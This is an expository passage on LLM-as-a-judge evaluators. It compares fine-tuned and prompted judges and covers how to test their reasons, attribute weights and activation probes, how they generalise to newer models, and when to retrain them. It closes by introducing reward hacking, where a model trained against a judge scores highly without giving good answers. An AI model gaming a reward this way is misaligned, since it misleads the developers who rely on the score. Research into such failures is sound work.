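There seems to be no published test that gives a current frontier model, in its prompt, the same human-labelled pairs that a smaller judge was trained on. Such a test would need at least four judges. The first two would use the same open model, one prompted with the labelled pairs and the other fine-tuned on them with LoRA, to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The third would be a frontier model prompted with the same pairs, since that is the alternative most developers have. The fourth would be the same frontier model without the pairs, to measure how much they help it. All the prompted judges should get the full annotation guideline and be allowed to reason.

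The number of labels should vary, perhaps from 8 to 2,000, because a trained judge's advantage over a prompted one may depend on it more than on anything else. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared training with prompting on a task other than judging. A model did as well with three examples in the prompt as it did after training on 5,000. Training kept helping as the data grew, but adding more examples to the prompt eventually made results worse, with a sharp drop beyond about 900. If judges behave similarly, prompting would be better with a few dozen labels and training with thousands, but nobody can yet say how many labels training needs to overtake prompting.

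The Reddit TLDR dataset is suitable for comparing trained and prompted judges. It contains posts with two candidate summaries and a record of which one a person preferred. *One Adapts to Any* removed annotators with few judgments, which left 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. Researchers could train one judge and prompt another with some of a person's labels, then test both on the rest. If a pair takes about 500 tokens, 2,000 examples would fill a million-token prompt, which is near the limit for many models.

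Researchers should also repeat each comparison with several random sets of labels. With only eight examples, which eight are chosen could easily affect the result more than whether the judge is prompted or trained.

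## Finding out what a verdict depends on

Two judges can agree with people equally often but respond to quite different things. The conceptual-reasoning judge might have learned to recognise weak arguments or just to distrust AI writing, which is why its developers tested it on rewritten critiques. People call a judge interpretable for at least three different reasons:

- It states reasons for its verdicts.
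- Someone can predict its choices from named qualities of the responses, such as accuracy or length.
- Someone can read its internal workings, meaning the activations it computes on the way to a verdict.

A judge can have one of these properties without the others. A commercial model, for example, may write fluent reasons for its verdicts even though its provider keeps the activations private. The claim that trained judges are easier to interpret therefore needs a separate test for each property.

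### Reasons that a judge writes

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a judge to write reasons lets people check those reasons and makes the judge less likely than a scalar reward model to pick up biases in the labels. In one of the paper's examples, a prism has a volume of 96 and a base area of 16, and the two answers give its height as 6 and 5. A reward model returns only two scores, such as 5 and 1. The paper's judge, Con-J, writes that the second answer contains a calculation error, which a reader can verify.

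To train Con-J, the researchers had Qwen2-7B judge each pair eight times. They also told it which answer was better, once correctly and once incorrectly, and asked for a judgment to match. They then used DPO to contrast judgments that had the right verdict with ones that didn't. The table gives accuracy on three private commercial datasets:

| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
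| Qwen2-7B before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar reward model, same labels | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Con-J's lead over the reward model was statistically significant only for creative writing.

There is better evidence that writing reasons protects against bias. Ye and colleagues lengthened the correct answers in their maths training data, then tested the judges on ordinary pairs. When the correct answer was the shorter one, Con-J was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a version trained without reasons. Average accuracy across all the ordinary pairs was about the same for both versions.

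None of this shows that the reasons produced the verdicts. The training method gives grounds for doubt, since Qwen could argue for whichever answer the researchers told it to prefer. As the training data grew from 2,000 to 64,000 contrasting pairs of judgments, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because the labels covered only the verdict, so training improved the verdicts more than the reasoning.

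In one problem, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for three days and must finish it in two more. The question is how much they must build on each of those two days. The correct answer is 475 metres, but one response miscalculates and gives 700. Con-J called this response accurate, then chose the other one. The verdict was right, but the stated reason can't explain it. When the reason didn't clearly support the verdict, Con-J's accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 85.0% overall, so a mismatch is at least a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

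Con-J and the reward model are both trained judges, so this comparison doesn't show that training makes a judge more interpretable than prompting does. A prompted judge can also write reasons for its verdicts.

### Causes that the reasons leave out

One way to test a judge's reasons is to change something irrelevant and see whether the judge mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses by age or type of author, then swapped the labels without changing the text. Judges consistently favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950. They also favoured responses attributed to an expert, then an unspecified human, then a language model, and lastly an unknown source.

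*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) combines two measures. The *verdict shift rate* is how often the verdict changes when the labels are swapped, and the *cue acknowledgment rate* is how often the written justification mentions the label. If verdicts shift often but justifications rarely mention the label, the justifications leave out something that affected the verdict. Judges shifted more often on creative writing than on factual explanations, and mentioned the labels less often. A high acknowledgment rate would make the problem easier to notice, though it wouldn't make the judge fair.

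*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also changed labels and found that judges frequently wrote justifications to fit them. A more structured chain of thought reduced the problem. The experiments covered only summaries. The results have no confidence intervals, so it's hard to say how large the improvement was.

Another test is whether a reason helps someone predict how the model will answer another question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this test for language models in general. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and guesses how the same model will answer the follow-up. It does this once with the model's explanation and once without.

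In such tests, explanations can raise accuracy by making the predictor guess more often. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), chain-of-thought explanations from GPT-3.5 raised GPT-4.1's prediction accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points on four sets of follow-up questions. But the explanations also made GPT-4.1 more willing to guess. Its accuracy on the questions it did guess on changed by only −1.7 to +3.5 points, so most of the gain came from extra guesses.

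### Editing the quality a reason cites

A developer can test a particular reason by changing the quality it mentions. In the pair of history notes from Chen and colleagues' study, one response dates the founding of the USA to 1775 and the other lists 14 dated events. Suppose a judge picks the list and gives the wrong date as its reason. The test then has four steps:

1. Correct the date to 1776 and leave everything else alone.
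2. Make a control version with an equally small change that the reason doesn't mention, such as a harmless rewording.
3. Run the original, the corrected version and the control in both orders, and record the probability of the list winning.
4. Repeat this on many pairs with similar reasons and average the results.

If the list's probability of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.72 after the correction but only to 0.88 after the control edit, the date accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.18 drop. If both edits have the same small effect, the date probably had no special influence, regardless of what the judge wrote. If a judge doesn't provide probabilities, the developer can use the share of repeated runs in which the list wins.

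A stated reason can be true even if fixing the problem it names leaves the verdict unchanged. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of requests that a system of explicit rules has denied. If two rules each justify a denial, fixing the problem under one rule still leaves the request denied, even though the explanation correctly named that problem. The weaker history response likewise has faults besides the date, including a repeated word and a lack of detail.

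The developer can correct the faults in every combination. Three faults make eight versions, including the original, which means 16 judgments if each version is judged in both orders. If correcting only the date or only the repetition leaves the verdict unchanged, but correcting both changes it, either fault was enough on its own to make the response lose. The developer can also put the wrong date into the better response and see whether the judge gives it a lower probability of winning.

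These edits require only the judge's input and output, so they work on commercial and open models, whether the judge is trained or prompted. If a judge returns only a letter, the developer has to guess which qualities to edit.

### A formula with 87 named qualities

Interpretability in the second sense can be studied without relying on the judge's own explanations. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models to judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets. Each model picked the better response and also picked which one had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity, empathy and factual accuracy. The study asked about every attribute in a separate call and in both response orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

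They then fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choices from its attribute judgments:

P(judge chooses A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d is +1 if the judge picks A as having more of the attribute in both orders, −1 if it picks B in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Each weight w measures how strongly that attribute is associated with the judge's choice, and b measures any general tendency to choose A.

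A pair from the study shows how this works. Someone asks for the best home workout routine. Response A says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while response B lists exercises. Nearly all the models found B more specific, and A more insightful and more heavily qualified, so the three values of d are −1, +1 and +1. Suppose two judges have these weights, with b = 0:

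| Attribute | d | Weight for judge 1 | Weight for judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Insightfulness | +1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Qualification | +1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum of w × d | | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of choosing A | | 40% | 65% |

The judges choose different winners from the same differences. The formula also predicts the effect of an edit. If someone made A as specific as B without changing anything else, judge 1's sum would rise to 0.8 and its probability of choosing A to 69%. A developer can make that edit and check the prediction.

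The real judges disagreed over this pair in much the same way. Of the 19 models in the main analysis, 8 chose A and 11 chose B, although all 19 called B more specific. (Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models because those models chose the second response about 80% of the time when comparing attributes.) Across the whole collection, two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

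### How much the judges really agree

The 85.9% figure covers only attributes on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which was about 22% of the possible comparisons. The overall choices were not filtered this way, because the judges made them in only one order. When Cao and colleagues used a single order for the attributes too, agreement across all pairs was 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for overall choices. The judges therefore agree more about attributes than about overall choices only when answers that change with the order are excluded.

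Judges that chose different winners also agreed less about some of the qualities that matter most. Across all 21 models, they agreed on final-answer correctness in 66.0% of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Judges often seem to disagree because they differ about which answer is right, as well as about how much correctness matters.

The weights reflect stable differences between judges. Weights fitted on separate halves of the data were very similar for the same judge (estimated reliability of at least 0.91), while the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave instruction-following more weight than correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness.

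On pairs it hadn't seen, the formula predicted a judge's choice 82.2% of the time on average, which is useful but leaves almost one choice in five unexplained. Two judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every attribute both had answered consistently, counting only cases with at least 20 such attributes. The weights describe a judge's behaviour but don't show how the model computes its verdict. The formula can also divide credit arbitrarily between related attributes such as depth and detail, so a low weight doesn't prove that an attribute is unimportant.

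None of the 21 models was a specialised judge, so these results don't show whether training makes a judge's choices easier to predict. A developer could test this by fitting the formula to the same model before and after training. This could work even if the fine-tuned judge returns only a letter, because the attribute judgments could come from other models. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority view of all 19, prediction accuracy hardly changed, at 82.0%.

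### Changing the weights instead of the judge

The formula can also adapt a judge to a new standard. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments but fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. This *reweighting* raised average accuracy on held-out pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 94.4% on one dataset with an unusually easy pattern, in which correct answers were plain and wrong ones elaborate. Excluding that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points.

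For four judges, Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with LoRA and with a rubric naming the six attributes that had the largest weights:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| LoRA, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
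| LoRA, all training labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting, all training labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Six-attribute rubric | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat LoRA on all four judges. With all 35,156 training labels, LoRA won on the three Qwen models, probably because reweighting has little to learn but can only combine the existing attribute judgments, while LoRA can change how the model assesses the responses. The researchers ran LoRA only once in each setting, so some of the smaller gaps might change with another run.

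Reweighting did clearly better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. With the rubric, predictions of the judges' choices from their original attribute judgments were also 2.6 to 3.5 points less accurate. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the attributes, so a developer who writes one shouldn't assume that the judge simply applies its criteria.

Reweighting can make a judge much less accurate when the main question is whether an answer is correct. On JudgeBench, it lowered Kimi K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%. The weights stay the same whatever the request needs, so they can override a correct verdict because the other response is clearer or more detailed. The full version also takes 174 calls per pair, though a version with six attributes takes 12 and gave most of the gain.

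The fitted weights can also help a developer check the labels. Always choosing the more verbose response would match 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. A judge trained on Nectar could easily learn to favour verbose responses, and its agreement with Nectar's labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Fitting a small model to the judge's reasons

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also fitted small regression models to a judge's output, but used its written reasons instead of named attributes. If φ(e) is the embedding of the reason e and the judge gives response A a probability p, the fitted model predicts

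P(A is better) = sigmoid(θ · φ(e) + w log(p / (1 − p)) + c).

If θ and c are zero and w is one, this reduces to the judge's own probability. Training can then adjust it if the reasons contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect.

They sometimes do. In another version, the judge rated each response separately, and the small model used the difference between the embeddings of the judge's two reasons. On Offset Bias, a set of pairs with fluent but flawed answers, Llama-3.1-8B's own ratings picked the right response 61.5% of the time. The small model, trained on about 680 labels, reached 80.0%, while Llama fine-tuned on the same labels reached 72.3%.

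On Nectar, whose labels come from GPT-4, fine-tuning Llama reached 77.0% accuracy, much better than the small model's 63.5% with separate ratings and 69.4% with a single comparison. Llama's own comparisons were right 71.0% of the time, so neither version of the small model improved on them.

The small model can make a judge more accurate without making it much easier to understand. Llama's embedding has 4,096 numbers, none labelled with a quality such as "clarity" or "correctness". But the result on Offset Bias shows that a judge's reasons can contain useful information that is missing from its verdict.

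### Reading a judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict the human label from the activations of 50 open generative judges. They ran each judge on each pair in both orders and saved its activations just before it gave a verdict. They did not change the judges' weights.

The smaller of the two kinds of probe applies the model's final output step to every layer to get a provisional verdict from each, and learns how much weight to give each layer. It has 41 trainable parameters for a model with 40 layers. The larger probe takes the activations themselves as input, compressed to 48 numbers.

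Their most striking result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues designed to mislead judges. The judges' verdicts matched 45.6% of the labels, even after the researchers averaged both orders, while the larger probe matched 84.6%. However, only the probe learned from this benchmark's labels, so part of the gap could come from learning how the benchmark works.

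A probe could score well by relying on length, since choosing the shorter answer would match 79.9% of these labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations. The larger probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. On a set of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdicts scored 48.2%. The activations therefore contain information about quality beyond these surface features, but the gain is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

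The next table compares the probes with the judges' verdicts on all eight benchmarks. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that knows only the lengths of the answers:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Smaller probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
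| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The gain almost disappears on JudgeBench, and on HH-RLHF the probes do worse than the averaged verdicts. Probes also have no advantage on two sets of single-response ratings, where there is no second answer to compare for length or position.

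Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest measuring how well length predicts the labels before training a probe. They found that probes were worthwhile when length alone reached about 75%, though this threshold comes from only eight benchmarks. This fits their view that surface features distort the verdict while better information remains inside the model. But probes that had partly learned to use length would produce the same pattern, so a developer should repeat the length controls before relying on a probe.

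### Probes compared with fine-tuning

Mukherjee and Sitaram also fine-tuned all 24 billion parameters of Mistral Small on 3,349 human labels and fitted the smaller probe to the same labels. On 590 test pairs, the original judge was right 70.0% of the time, the fine-tuned judge 65.9% and the probe 75.3%. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.6% to 56.9% but raised it on the other pairs from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%.

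The researchers used a standard training recipe without tuning its settings, and they explicitly don't claim that a probe beats well-tuned fine-tuning. Their own LoRA results support this caution. They gave LoRA and the smaller probe the same 256 labels on four judges and three benchmarks:

| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
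| Probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| LoRA | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

LoRA did much better than the probe on two benchmarks and tied with it on the third. The probe made the safety judgments worse. In Cao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, LoRA gained little or nothing from 256 labels per dataset. How well LoRA works with few labels depends on the data and the training recipe, so one study is not enough to rule it out.

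### Information that the judge may not use

A probe can find information in a judge's activations that played no part in the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: that a probe can predict the label from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information the probe found. They have evidence for the first two but not the third.

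To test the second claim, they changed the activations of 41 judges while the models were running. In one experiment, they copied in activations from a run on a different version of the input. This began to change the verdict at a median of 58% of the network's depth, but the final verdict only became readable at about 91%. A developer who looks for the verdict only in the last layers may therefore miss the computation that decides it.

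Disabling a few selected attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a pattern of activations linked to length. Removing it largely eliminated the preference for longer answers but didn't improve agreement with people, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate.

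Some tools for reading activations can also misidentify which components matter. One common method, *direct logit attribution*, estimates how much each component contributes directly to the final output. Its rankings correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of disabling components. It misses indirect effects through later parts of the network, which made up 82% of the measured biased effect. Explanations based on activations therefore need to be tested by intervention, just as written reasons do by editing.

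All this work requires access to the model's weights, but it doesn't require fine-tuning. Of the 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram probed, 44 were general-purpose models and six were built as judges. Fine-tuning a commercial model through its provider doesn't give the developer access to the model's activations. A developer who wants to inspect a judge's internals should therefore choose an open model, and can decide separately whether to fine-tune it.

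Training might still change how well a judge's verdicts reflect the information inside the model. On LLMBar, Skywork-Critic-8B, a trained judge, gave the best verdicts, but Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, had the best probe. Mistral Small is three times the size, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training. A fairer test would probe one model before and after it is trained as a judge. If its verdicts improved but the probe's accuracy stayed the same, training would mainly have taught the model to express information it already had.

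## How trained judges fail on new tasks, newer models and as a training signal

Researchers usually test a trained judge on pairs like those it was trained on. A developer may later want it to apply another criterion, compare answers from models released after its training, or supply the reward for training another model. A good score on the original test is weak evidence that the judge will do any of these well.

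### New tasks and formats

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four early trained judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of responses, Prometheus to rate single responses, and Auto-J to do both. The table's first three columns give the share of pairs on which the judge matched the label, and the last gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the labelled ones.

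| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing directly | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, rating each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

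Trained judges got worse mostly when the task format changed. Prometheus was nearly useless at comparing two responses directly, but regained some of its performance when it rated each response separately and a program compared the ratings. Judges coped better with new pairs in a familiar format, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

The trained judges also did badly on the pairs that Zeng and colleagues designed to mislead, like the one about Catalonia. Across four sets of such pairs, they matched 17% to 47% of the labels, worse than chance, while GPT-4 matched 64% to 77%. The trained judges had apparently learned to prefer the more polished answer.

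A trained judge also stops responding to its prompt. When Huang, Qu and colleagues prompted Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% under its ordinary prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving their verdict first even when prompted to reason first. Adding two to four labelled examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%.

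But the evidence is mixed. A prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not lost all ability to follow instructions. Adding examples to the prompt also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, although the paper says examples helped the prompted models.

Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data: a Vicuna model that writes its verdict, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their verdicts were also much more similar to one another than to GPT-4's.

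This experiment shows that a small classifier can do well on some of these tests. It is weaker evidence that the larger judges learned nothing more, since models trained on the same labels should agree even if they have learned the task properly. The larger judges' failure to follow new instructions is stronger evidence of that. Janusko and colleagues later found, similarly, that a Qwen judge with a trained soft prompt rated replies just as well after they removed its rubric.

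A developer can easily test whether a judge follows a changed criterion by asking it to pick the *worse* response in pairs that have an obvious winner. A judge that follows instructions should reverse nearly all its verdicts. One that keeps choosing the better response is unlikely to follow a more subtle change of criterion.

### Finding the verdicts to distrust

Huang, Qu and colleagues also propose an indicator of when a trained judge has left familiar ground. It starts from the entropy of the judge's output, averaged over its T tokens:

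H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t. Entropy is low when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one token. The indicator compares the judge with the base model it came from. Written so that a higher value means more confidence, it is

confidence = H_base − H_judge.

Suppose the output is a single letter. If the base model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 and the judge splits it 0.95 to 0.05, the entropies are 0.67 and 0.20, and the confidence is the difference, 0.47. If the judge also splits 0.6 to 0.4, the confidence is zero, because training has added no certainty about this pair.

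The indicator separated better verdicts from worse ones. JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the more confident half of PandaLM's test, compared with 67.5% of a random half. But selecting by the judge's entropy alone, without the comparison to the base model, gave 78.0%, and on safety comparisons it did better than the full indicator. A developer could reasonably start with entropy alone.

Sending the less confident half of JudgeLM's cases to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing cases by confidence accounts for roughly 3 of the 8 points gained, and using GPT-4 for half the cases accounts for the rest.

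### Harder pairs and broader training

*JudgeBench* exposed similar weaknesses on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one not, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. These results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Judge | Preparation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | Trained | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Trained | 25.1% |
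| Auto-J-13B | Trained | 36.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Trained | 53.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | 80.9% |

A pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, or right in one and tied in the other. A judge that picked a winner at random separately for each order would therefore score 25%, about the same as JudgeLM-7B. The paper describes most of the trained judges as well below the 50% expected from guessing, which slightly understates how they compare with chance.

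Some failures were also mechanical. PandaLM and JudgeLM could read only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 judgments, and one version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246. Anyone who uses an old judge on longer or harder texts should count truncated inputs, ties and unreadable verdicts before concluding that it judges poorly.

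Many early judges were built on weak base models and trained on easy pairs, which seem to have been bigger problems than fine-tuning itself. The two Skywork judges beat the Llama models they were fine-tuned from by 12.6 and 5.1 points. By 2026, the best prompted models matched nearly all of JudgeBench's labels.

One reply to the classifier criticism is to train judges on more kinds of judging. SFR-Judge and FARE were both trained on several judging formats, but their benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of that variety. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested the effect of variety more directly by training models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The training partly carried over to new tasks in related domains. In some cases it didn't, such as when the texts came from a familiar domain but the question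 about them was completely different.

A developer risks that failure by reusing a helpfulness judge to compare the same chatbot's answers for safety. Martin and Roger found that mixing in general instruction-following data, when done well, reduced the problem and kept the gains from classification training.

The training method may also affect how well a judge handles a new format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges to rate single images and then asked them to compare two. The judge with supervised training struggled with the comparisons, while the one with reinforcement learning adapted much better. Only the format was new, since both had already seen the underlying tasks of judging image quality relative to a text and image safety. It's unclear whether the result holds for judges of text.

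The claim that trained judges are merely classifiers fits the four early judges fairly well but is too strong as a general rule. Broader training helps, though the evidence is still thin. However broadly a judge was trained, it needs to be tested again on each new task.

### Answers from newer models

Even when the task stays the same, the answers change as chatbots improve. Singh and colleagues studied this with about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. They sampled 20 answers per problem from each of several models. They then divided the models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were generally newer. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

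They trained judges from three base models in three ways: supervised training on judgments written by GPT-4o, DPO on right and wrong judgments, and both together. No judge trained on answers from its own base model. Each training set had 70,000 examples, and the weak and strong sets used the same problems, so harder questions could not explain a difference between them.

The table gives consistent accuracy on problems that were not in the training data. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point.

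| Base model | Training | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral-8B | Supervised | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
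| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-24B | Supervised | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

All nine judges trained on answers from weak models did worse on answers from strong models, by 3.6 points on average. The three base models, which were only prompted, lost an average of 3.5 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the answers rather than the training, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that trained judges are not future-proof.

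How much a judge gains from retraining is a better measure of how outdated it has become. On strong answers, judges trained on strong answers beat those trained on weak ones by 4.1 points on average. The gain was 1.1 points with supervised training, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both objectives. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B trained with both.

An outdated judge could still be much better than an untrained one. Mistral-24B scored 38.0% on strong answers with only a prompt, 65.2% after training with both objectives on weak answers, and 71.1% after the same training on strong ones. Training on weak answers therefore provided about four-fifths of the gain from training on strong ones.

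Judges transferred more easily from strong answers to weak ones than the reverse. On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers were on average only about a point worse than judges trained on weak answers. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge instead of keeping one for each generation of chatbots.

Singh and colleagues also updated the old DPO judges by training them for one more pass, this time on strong answers. This raised Llama's accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points and Mistral-24B's by 0.7, but didn't change Ministral's. In the paper's full results, the updated judges remain about 4 points behind new judges trained from scratch, although its discussion suggests that updating nearly closes this gap. The new judges were trained on the strong answers for three passes rather than one, so longer updating might have closed some of the gap.

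The trained judges had more trouble with new problems than with new models. Their accuracy was 4.9 points higher on average for new answers to problems from the training data than for answers to unfamiliar problems. Mistral-24B, trained with both objectives on strong answers, scored 81.3% on familiar problems and 71.1% on new ones. The untrained model scored about the same on both, so the new problems weren't harder. The judges had probably memorised something about the familiar problems, such as their correct answers.

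The pattern was the same but weaker on a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Neither dataset covers matters of taste, and the study did not include judges trained with reinforcement learning, so its figures are useful for initial planning but may not hold for every judge.

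### When to test and retrain

The release of a new model is a better trigger for testing than a date in the calendar, because a judge doesn't get worse unless its inputs or its purpose change. The following schedule turns Singh and colleagues' results into practice:

| Event | Test | Reason to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| A new model's answers enter the comparisons | About 500 newly labelled pairs from that model, on requests absent from training | A trial judge trained on some of the new model's other answers clearly beats the old one |
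| Users begin to ask different kinds of question | The same test on the new questions, reported separately | The judge falls behind a prompted alternative on those questions |
| The criterion or output format changes | Pairs with an obvious winner under the new instructions, before any use | The verdicts don't follow the new instructions |
| No known change | About 200 recent pairs every few months | A large fall, confirmed on a second sample |

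The smaller the expected fall in a judge's score, the more new pairs a developer needs to detect it. If a judge scored 70% on a large old test, 200 new pairs give a developer an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 9 points. Detecting a fall of 4 points as reliably takes about 1,000 pairs, so a routine check on 200 will often miss the kind of decline that Singh and colleagues measured.

Comparing the old judge with a retrained one on the same pairs is more efficient. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of pairs, about 470 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gain. The old judge's lower score on strong answers doesn't by itself show that retraining would help, because an untrained model's score would probably have fallen too.

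On this evidence, retraining from the base model is safer than briefly updating the old judge. Training on a mixture of old and new answers may work better than training on new ones alone, but the study didn't test this. The developer should keep some older pairs to check that the new judge still handles them, and should try newer base models at the same time. Whether a gain of 4 or 5 points is worthwhile depends on the price of retraining.

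The rule about unfamiliar questions doesn't apply to a judge that will always grade the same problems, such as those in an exam. Training on those problems is sensible, but the developer then needs to test the judge on new answers to them and shouldn't expect the score to hold for other problems.

### Training another model against a judge

Providing a training signal is harder for a judge than handling new tasks or newer models. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores as the reward, so if the model being trained finds a way to score highly without giving good answers, training reinforces that too. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

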